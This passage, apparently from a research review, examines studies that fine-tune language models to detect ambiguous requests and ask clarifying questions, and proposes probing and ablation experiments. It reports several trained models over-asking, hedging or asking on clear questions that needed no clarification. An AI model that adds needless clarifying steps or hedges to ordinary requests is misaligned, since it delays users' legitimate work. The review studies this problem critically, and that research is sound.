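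The amount of training needed also helps indicate whether fine-tuning unlocks an existing ability or teaches a new one, because unlocking should take fewer examples. PragReST used fewer than 3,000 examples in its first stage, a small number, but a model can learn a narrow new skill from that many. Plotting accuracy after 10, 100 and 1,000 examples would be more informative than a single final score.

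If fine-tuning on one phenomenon also improves a model's performance on others, the model is less likely to have learned only the answer format or the content of one test. But this transfer doesn't show whether fine-tuning unlocked an existing ability or taught a new one, because a new ability could also transfer.

Researchers could make this distinction, as they could for ambiguity, by probing a model before and after fine-tuning. They could train probes to predict whether a reply implies yes or no, then check whether fine-tuning improves the probes' accuracy or only the model's answers. Ruis and colleagues checked their exchanges for words that give away the answer and found no sign of any, so those exchanges would suit this test.

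None of these training studies reports such a comparison. The closest result comes from Kwon, whose probes identified whether people wanted recognition or criticism 99% of the time in the base versions of two models, about as well as in the tuned versions, so instruction tuning didn't create that representation. But the people in those messages said fairly directly what they wanted, and the result may not hold for replies like "I have to work".

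Researchers could run the same comparison for ambiguity on the OLMo-2 models, which are public at all three stages. They would need to probe the model at each stage on ambiguous and clear questions of the same length, and record how often it asks for clarification. They should also place some of the ambiguous questions after a conversation that settles the meaning, such as one about LeBron James. If training improves how the model uses an existing signal, the probe's accuracy should stay about the same across stages. The model should ask about the league more often when the conversation doesn't settle it, but no more often when it does.

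## Fine-tuning to detect ambiguity and ask about it

To train a model to ask clarifying questions, researchers must decide which requests call for them. They have based this on annotators' labels, replies from other models, simulated conversations and, in one case, the output probabilities of the model they were training. The last approach comes closest to testing whether a model can learn to act on something it already represents.

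### Using the model's own uncertainty to choose examples

A question that is ambiguous to an annotator may have only one reading for a model that knows less. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity*, therefore let a model's own uncertainty determine which questions it should learn to ask about. Their method has four steps:

1. The model answers the AmbigQA training questions. The researchers keep the clear questions that it answers correctly and set aside the ones it gets wrong. An ambiguous question counts as wrong if the model answers it instead of asking.
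2. For each question set aside, the model writes a more specific version, or repeats the question if it seems clear. The researchers measure how much the model's uncertainty falls.
3. If it falls by more than a threshold, they treat the question as ambiguous, whatever the annotators' label. They pair it with a request for clarification, which is either a stock phrase or one that the model writes itself.
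4. They fine-tune the model on equal numbers of these questions and the clear ones from the first step.

For example, Llama 2 7B expanded "How many pages in a brave new world?" to specify the 1932 edition of Aldous Huxley's book. It then wrote a question about which edition the user wanted.

The measure of uncertainty is the average entropy over the N tokens of the question x:

H(x) = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σᵥ pᵢ(v) log pᵢ(v)

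gain = H(x) − H(x̂)

Here pᵢ(v) is the probability the model gives token v at position i, and x̂ is the more specific version. The threshold for the gain was 0.1.

This entropy measures how predictable the words of the question are, rather than how much the model's answers vary, so extra words can lower the average without resolving any ambiguity. "Huxley" is almost certain after "Aldous", so it adds a token with an entropy near zero. If a question of 10 tokens has an average entropy of 3 and the rewrite adds 5 tokens with an average of 1.5, the new average is 2.5 and the gain is 0.5. One could test for this problem by expanding "What is the capital of France?" to "What is the capital of France, the country in Western Europe?" The original question is already clear, so the gain should be close to zero if it measures ambiguity.

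Kim and colleagues tested the trained models on SituatedQA and on three sets of quiz and search questions, half of which GPT-4o had made vague. The table compares F1 scores for detecting ambiguous questions between their method and training on all 10,036 AmbigQA questions with the annotators' labels. The column for always asking is calculated from the number of ambiguous and clear questions in each test.

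| Test | Always asking | Llama 2 7B, annotators' labels | Llama 2 7B, own uncertainty | Mistral 7B, annotators' labels | Mistral 7B, own uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SituatedQA, places | 33.8% | 41.5% | 43.1% | 41.3% | 42.1% |
| SituatedQA, times | 38.5% | 36.9% | 41.9% | 33.7% | 40.7% |
| TriviaQA, made vague | 66.7% | 71.3% | 75.7% | 76.4% | 82.1% |
| WebQuestions, made vague | 66.7% | 73.8% | 76.6% | 74.7% | 79.5% |
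| FreebaseQA, made vague | 66.7% | 80.3% | 84.9% | 84.7% | 89.2% |

Training on the models' own uncertainty worked better than training on the annotators' labels in every row, with less than a third as many examples. But on SituatedQA, neither did much better than asking for clarification on every question, and for questions about times, training on the annotators' labels did worse than that. The higher scores come from questions that GPT-4o had made very vague, such as "Who wrote a 19th century novel?"

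The method also caused less unnecessary asking than the other kinds of training in every comparison. Kim and colleagues took clear questions that a model had answered correctly before training and measured what share it asked about afterwards.

The scoring gives credit for any reply that contains a word such as "ambiguous" or "clarify", so a model can get credit without identifying what is unclear. Models trained on stock phrases did about as well as those trained on specific questions. Even the specific questions sometimes failed to address the ambiguity. Given a question about where *The Old Man and the Sea* was published, Llama 2 correctly added "in the usa", but then generated a question about which book the title referred to.

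### Does the model's own uncertainty matter?

Kim and colleagues tested whether the choice of examples mattered for Llama 2 7B by keeping the clear training questions fixed and varying how they selected the ambiguous ones. On SituatedQA's questions about places, F1 was 35.0% with the annotated questions that had the smallest gains, 39.3% with a random selection and 41.0% with those that had the largest gains. It reached 43.1% when they ignored the annotators' labels and used the questions with the largest gains overall. The four methods ranked in the same order on the other three datasets they tried.

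This suggests that selecting examples by gain yields useful ones, but they might be useful for any model. Large gains could mark the most obviously vague questions. A better test would train Mistral on examples selected using Llama 2's gains. If each model learned best from examples selected using its own gains, its own uncertainty would matter.

Zhang, Knox and Choi ran something close to this test. They trained three models to ask clarifying questions that distinguish between possible answers, which came either from annotators or from Llama 2 7B's predictions. Using Llama 2's answers instead of the annotators' raised F1 by 2.4 percentage points for Llama 2, 1.5 for Llama 3 and 0.6 for Gemma. Llama 2 gained the most, as we would expect if training data should match what a model knows. But the differences are small, and Llama 2 may just have been the easiest model to improve. Ruling that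 out would require repeating the experiment with Gemma's predictions.

Kim and colleagues' method can also confuse ambiguity with ignorance. The examples that train the model to ask for clarification may include clear questions that it answered wrongly, while the examples that train it to answer are all questions it got right. The model could therefore learn to ask whenever it doesn't know the answer.

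The method uses uncertainty only to select training examples, so the trained model need not use it when deciding whether to ask. If most of the selected questions lack a year, for example, the model could learn to ask whenever a question lacks a year. The method also reads output probabilities rather than hidden states, so it doesn't show which internal signal, if any, the model learned to use. *CLAIM* (2026) also builds its training data from uncertainty, without human preference labels, and it leaves open whether the trained model uses that uncertainty.

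### Preferred and rejected replies

Ellinger and Groh instead used pairs of replies for training, with questions like "Why can it fly?" asked after a mention of a helicopter, an owl and a drum. Their full test has 227 conversations in which two things fit the question and 52 in which only one does. It covers eight properties, including being able to fly, being sweet and being made of wood.

A reply counts as correct if it asks for clarification, hedges about at least one of the things, or answers for both things that fit. These are the results for the English conversations in which two things fit:

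| Model | Correct | Correct and mentions only the things that fit | Correct when asked for simple language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.1% | 36.6% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.8% | 29.5% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 61.2% | 4.0% | 48.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.5% | 5.7% | 11.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.1% | 7.1% | 5.3% |

GPT-4o evidently had the knowledge to cover both the helicopter and the owl, but it mostly stopped doing so when the user added "Respond in simple language." That looks more like a change in how it replied than a failure to detect the second reading. Telling it to resolve the ambiguity with common sense first also lowered its score, from 81% to 44%, because about half the time it covered only one of the two.

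Ellinger and Groh then trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO, using pairs of preferred and rejected replies. A preferred reply might ask whether the user means the helicopter or the owl, and the rejected one might explain only how helicopters fly. The rejected replies came from Llama itself and the preferred ones mostly from other models. The 1,388 pairs were in five languages and, apart from 30 simple examples of asking for clarification, were all about flying.

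On the other seven properties, the share of correct replies rose from 13.5% to 96.5%, averaged over the five languages. With the request for simple language, it rose from 13.8% to 91.6%. The share of all replies that were correct and mentioned only the things that fit rose from about 4% to 41%. Training on flying therefore carried over to other properties, such as swimming and sweetness, though the questions all had the same form.

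The model may have learned mainly to avoid giving definite answers. About half of the preferred replies in its training data were answers, and 21% were clarifying questions. After training, it answered only 4% of the test questions without hedging and asked for clarification on 60%. One likely reason is that the rejected replies were mostly incomplete answers, so DPO made all answers less likely.

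The conversations with only one possible reading support this. The trained model was about as accurate on them as before, but it asked and hedged much more in all five languages. For example, if a conversation mentions only a helicopter and a drum, asking which one can fly is unnecessary. Only 9 of the 1,388 pairs came from such conversations, so the model had little chance to learn when to answer.

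Ellinger and Groh also tested the model on homonyms, which are words with several unrelated meanings. A reply passed if it gave more than one meaning or acknowledged that others existed. After training, the pass rate rose from 15% to 98% in French and from 7% to almost 100% in Russian. In English it was already 97% and rose by less than a point. When the prompt asked for simple language, the English rate fell from 64% to 61%. The training included no French or Russian homonyms, so the gains in those languages show some transfer. But none of the test homonyms came with a context that settled the meaning, so a model that always gave several meanings would have passed every time.

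### A small model with difficult clear examples

Including clear questions that look ambiguous can prevent much of this over-asking. He, Popa and Danilevsky (2026), in *A Small Model Asks Better*, studied systems that retrieve documents before answering. They assembled 3,892 conversations, of which 1,071 end in an ambiguous question, 2,000 in an obviously clear one and 821 in a clear one that looks ambiguous. In one conversation from the last group, the user asks when "this division" is available after saying that they work in the Northeast division.

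The researchers produced the difficult examples by having a language model write questions meant to be ambiguous, then checking each one by hand. They added the truly ambiguous questions to the ambiguous group and used those that the conversation resolved as the difficult clear examples. This is a good comparison because the same model wrote both kinds of question, and the only intended difference is whether the conversation settles the meaning.

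He and colleagues fine-tuned a Granite model with 3 billion parameters using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They compared it with models that had only a prompt explaining the task. The table shows how often each model asked for clarification:

| Model | Ambiguous | Obviously clear | Clear but looks ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 3B, fine-tuned | 91.3% | 0.5% | 3.8% |
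| Granite 4.1 3B, prompted | 26.9% | 12.0% | 44.3% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 48.1% | 9.5% | 7.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prompted | 90.4% | 27.5% | 41.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 93.3% | 27.5% | 51.9% |

Overall, the fine-tuned Granite model classified 96.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 79.4% for GPT-4o and 73.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was also better at listing the right options in its clarifying questions. However, the prompt gave the larger models no examples of how the annotators classified questions, while Granite was fine-tuned on 3,509 examples.

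The difficult examples were essential for limiting unnecessary clarifying questions. When He and colleagues trained a similar Granite model without them, it asked for clarification on 65% of the test questions that only looked ambiguous, up from 13%. It also asked about 97% of the truly ambiguous questions, up from 85%, so measuring only those would have made removing the examples look like an improvement.

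Some of the other results look suspiciously good. When the conversation came with retrieved documents, the fine-tuned model made no mistakes on 196 questions. Annotators had written the ambiguous questions separately, and the researchers had added them to existing conversations, about a quarter of them to conversations on a different topic. The clear questions were already part of their conversations, so the model could have learned to recognise questions that didn't belong rather than ambiguous ones.

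The results without documents are more convincing, because most of the difficult clear questions came from the same source as the ambiguous ones. The fine-tuned model asked for clarification on 84.5% of the ambiguous questions and 3.8% of the difficult clear ones. Another fine-tuned Granite model of about the same size was 90 to 93% accurate on two new subjects, banking and telecoms, but the researchers had prepared those questions in the same way.

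Before fine-tuning, Granite asked for clarification more often when a question only looked ambiguous than when it was ambiguous, so its behaviour gave no sign that it could tell the two apart. Fine-tuning may have taught it this distinction, or taught it to use a signal that prompting had not elicited.

### Rewards from simulated conversations

A clarifying question often looks unhelpful until the user has replied, so some researchers simulate the reply and reward the model based on the answer it then gives. Zhang, Knox and Choi had a model propose six clarifying questions for each search question. For each plausible answer to the search question, they simulated a user who wanted that answer. Each user replied to the clarifying questions, and the model answered after each reply. The researchers scored a clarifying question by the share of users who then got the answer they wanted, and a direct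 answer by the share of users it satisfied. They used these scores to build preference pairs for DPO.

For the MVP question, naming the basketball player satisfies one of the three users. Asking which league the user means satisfies all three if the model knows all the winners. If it knows only the basketball winner, asking satisfies one user, the same as answering, and the researchers broke ties in favour of answering. The reward therefore favours asking only when the model can use the reply, much as the value-of-information rule does.

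With Llama 2 7B, F1 was 21.1% when the model answered directly, 25.9% when it had learned to ask by imitating examples, and 32.8% after training on the simulated outcomes. Using a reward model that had learned from ratings of single replies gave only 28.3%. With Llama 3 8B, that reward model slightly lowered F1, while training on the simulated outcomes raised it by 5 points. These results support the idea that judging only the next reply is a poor way to teach a model to ask for clarification.

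These gains may be inflated, though, because asking also raised Llama 2's F1 on clear questions, from 25.4% to 38.3%. Clear questions need no clarification, so the simulated users probably gave hints. They knew the answer they wanted, and although the researchers discarded replies that contained it, a reply can narrow down the answer without stating it.

All of these models asked a clarifying question every time. Zhang, Knox and Choi also trained a version of Llama 2 that could choose between asking and answering directly, and it asked for clarification on about 56% of the questions. Its choices matched the annotators' ambiguity labels 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for choosing at random at the same rate. It was better at identifying when a direct answer would do, with an accuracy of 61.9% against 55.4% for random choices. So the model learned something about when asking is useful,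 but almost nothing about which questions people consider ambiguous.

### Learning to ask from longer tasks

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended this approach to longer conversations. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to help with documents, code and maths problems while GPT-4o mini played the user. Each conversation received the score

R = task score − min(λ · tokens, 1) + judge's rating

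where the second term penalises long conversations and the third is another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. The reward for a single reply is the average of R over several simulated continuations.

In one example, a user wanted a function to split a text file into tokens. The original Llama made up several requirements, such as converting everything to lower case, while the trained model asked about the user's preferences. A judge that saw only the next reply preferred the original Llama's response, but scoring the simulated conversations favoured the trained model's.

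The most informative test used a model that had trained only on coding tasks. Wu and colleagues gave it questions about short passages from Abg-CoQA, a dataset with ambiguous and clear questions:

| Model | Asks about ambiguous questions | Asks about clear questions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3% | 9.6% | 0.32 | 1.14 |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 27.7% | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% | 0.69 | 1.36 |

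The last two columns, calculated from the first two, give sensitivity and bias against asking. Training made the model much more willing to ask and somewhat better at choosing when to ask. Its sensitivity after training was about the same as GPT-4o's, so the two models differ mainly in how readily they ask.

We would expect roughly this result if Llama already had a weak signal of ambiguity but its preference for answering outweighed it. The training contained no ambiguous reading questions, yet the model became more selective on them. But the coding conversations could also have taught it to spot missing details in general. The judge's rating is also hard to interpret because it may reward asking questions that serve no purpose, and the model asked about more than a quarter of the clear questions.

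In a study where 201 participants wrote documents with an assistant, satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the original Llama, and participants finished 10.4% sooner. Participants took longer with a version of Llama prompted to ask questions than with either of the other two, and one complained that it repeated the same questions. Another participant had to repeat information to CollabLLM.

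Several newer methods apply reinforcement learning to clarification more directly. *SpeakRL* (2025) uses 25,000 synthetic dialogues and rewards agents for when they ask and what they ask about. It reports more successful tasks and shorter conversations, which is some evidence that the agents don't over-ask. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li and colleagues let a model ask a simulated user up to three times before answering, and report asking rates separately for ambiguous and clear questions. An earlier method, ACT, teaches models which action to take in a conversation by contrasting good and bad choices. According to *Let Me Clarify* (2026), ACT can outperform ordinary DPO and needs little data.

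*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) trains models to respond to a missing premise by requesting it, giving a conditional answer or declining. This improved responses to incomplete problems while keeping performance competitive on complete ones. But the study never supplies the premise a model requests, so it tests whether the model writes a suitable request, not whether it can use the reply. The scoring also uses the same categories as the reward.

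### Training that leaves the gap open

Rewards can also make models less likely to abstain from answering. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the stages of post-training and found that reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers reduced abstention. If only correct final answers are rewarded, asking a question earns no reward. Post-training as a whole made models better at abstaining on many kinds of unanswerable question, but not on those with underspecified context.

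Training a model to abstain doesn't guarantee that it acts on what it detects either. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that plain reinforcement learning made models both detect missing information and abstain more often, but they sometimes still noted in their reasoning that information was missing and then gave a definite answer. Since detection also improved, the training did more than make the models more willing to abstain.

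Two studies compare training with reading the model's internal signal directly, and they reach different conclusions. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking to stop reasoning and abstain when a problem lacked information. Its abstention accuracy was 83.4%, compared with 79.4% before training and 79.2% for the untrained model with a probe that interrupted its reasoning. In *You Only Pass Once*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether each approach still worked on new datasets. They first used a fixed direction in Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states to judge whether a passage contained the answer to a question, and accuracy fell by less than 3 points from 83%. When they trained the same judgement into LoRA weights, accuracy fell by 22 points and was lower than when they just asked the model.

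The difference may be due to the tests. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested on held-out examples from their training data, so a trained model could benefit from any regularity in how the problems were written. Luo and colleagues' result suggests that such regularities can replace the more general signal that the model already had. Neither study is about requests with several readings, but fine-tuning on AmbigQA could easily have the same effect.

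### The missing experiment

We can't tell from any of these studies whether fine-tuning gave a model a new ability or taught it to use a signal it already had. Researchers could test this by probing a model for ambiguity before and after fine-tuning it to ask. They could then remove the direction that the first probe found from the fine-tuned model's hidden states and check whether the model still asks mainly when a request is ambiguous. No published study appears to have done this for ambiguity.

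The closest results concern behaviours other than asking about ambiguity. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders trained on a base model to find directions that indicate whether the model recognises an entity, such as a person or film. Steering the chat version along these directions could make it refuse to answer questions about entities it knew, or make up facts about ones it didn't. The paper concludes that fine-tuning repurposed an existing mechanism.

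Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found an even clearer case in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*. They studied backtracking, where a reasoning model abandons a line of thought and tries another. Adding a direction taken from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B caused backtracking in a version fine-tuned for reasoning, but not in the base model. This is what we would expect if fine-tuning connects an unused signal to the output. But both studies relied on steering, which is stronger evidence that the old direction can affect the new behaviour than that the behaviour depends on it.

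The difficult part for ambiguity is choosing the original direction. Wang and colleagues define a direction as the difference between a model's average hidden states for underspecified financial questions and for the same questions with added context. They caution that this direction may partly represent the added context, and call for controls that add similar but irrelevant text. Zhang and colleagues' direction for Mistral would be a worse choice because it relies heavily on position 2070, where the model has its massive activations. Setting that position to zero might stop the model from asking questions only because it could no longer write coherent text.

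Researchers can reduce this risk by replacing the component along the direction with its average value:

h′ = h − [(h − μ) · u] u

Here u is the direction scaled to length 1 and μ is the average hidden state over ambiguous and clear questions. After the change, every question has the same value along u, so the direction no longer distinguishes ambiguous questions from clear ones. Removing random directions in the same way would show how much damage the procedure does by itself.

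The combinations of results would mean different things:

| First probe | Second probe | Selective asking after removal | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | About as accurate | Disappears | Fine-tuning gave an existing signal more influence |
| Accurate | About as accurate | Remains | The model uses another signal, or a copy that the removal missed |
| Near chance | Accurate | Remains | Fine-tuning taught the model to detect ambiguity |
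| Near chance | Near chance | Remains | The model uses a signal that linear probes can't detect |

"Selective" matters here. Suppose the fine-tuned model asks about 60% of ambiguous questions and 10% of clear ones. If removing the direction changes both rates to 30%, the model has lost its ability to choose which questions to ask about. If the rates fall to 30% and 2%, d′ is still about 1.53, so the direction affected how readily the model asks, not how well it detects ambiguity.

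For the second row, researchers could train another probe on the hidden states after the removal. If the new probe still detected ambiguity, they would need to remove its direction too and test again. They should also apply the first probe to the fine-tuned model without retraining it. If the first probe fails but a new one succeeds, the fine-tuned model represents ambiguity along a different direction, and they would learn little from removing the old one.

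The result in the first row would not show whether the original signal was unused or was outweighed by the preference for answering. Testing the model before fine-tuning could settle this. Even a model that never asks assigns some probability to a reply such as "Which league do you mean?" If that probability is higher for ambiguous questions, and removing the direction eliminates the difference, the signal had an effect but was outweighed. If the probability is the same for ambiguous and unambiguous questions, the signal was probably unused.

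*KV-Cache Patching* (2026) suggests another test. As a model reads a prompt, it stores vectors called keys and values for each token and uses them to process later tokens. The researchers gave an original model the stored vectors from its fine-tuned version. This was enough to make the original model show newly trained conventions and dispositions, but new capabilities mostly required the fine-tuned weights during the reply as well. If the original model asked about the league after receiving these vectors, fine-tuning must have changed how the model reads the question. Researchers would still need the probes to tell whether the vectors contained a newly learned signal or an old one that fine-tuning had amplified.

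These experiments would take little time and computing power. Kim and colleagues' fine-tuning took about half an hour on a single graphics processor, and Ellinger and Groh have published the code for theirs. The training data should include clear questions that look ambiguous, as He and colleagues' did. Otherwise the model may learn to ask about every question, and the experiments couldn't show whether the removal affects selective asking.
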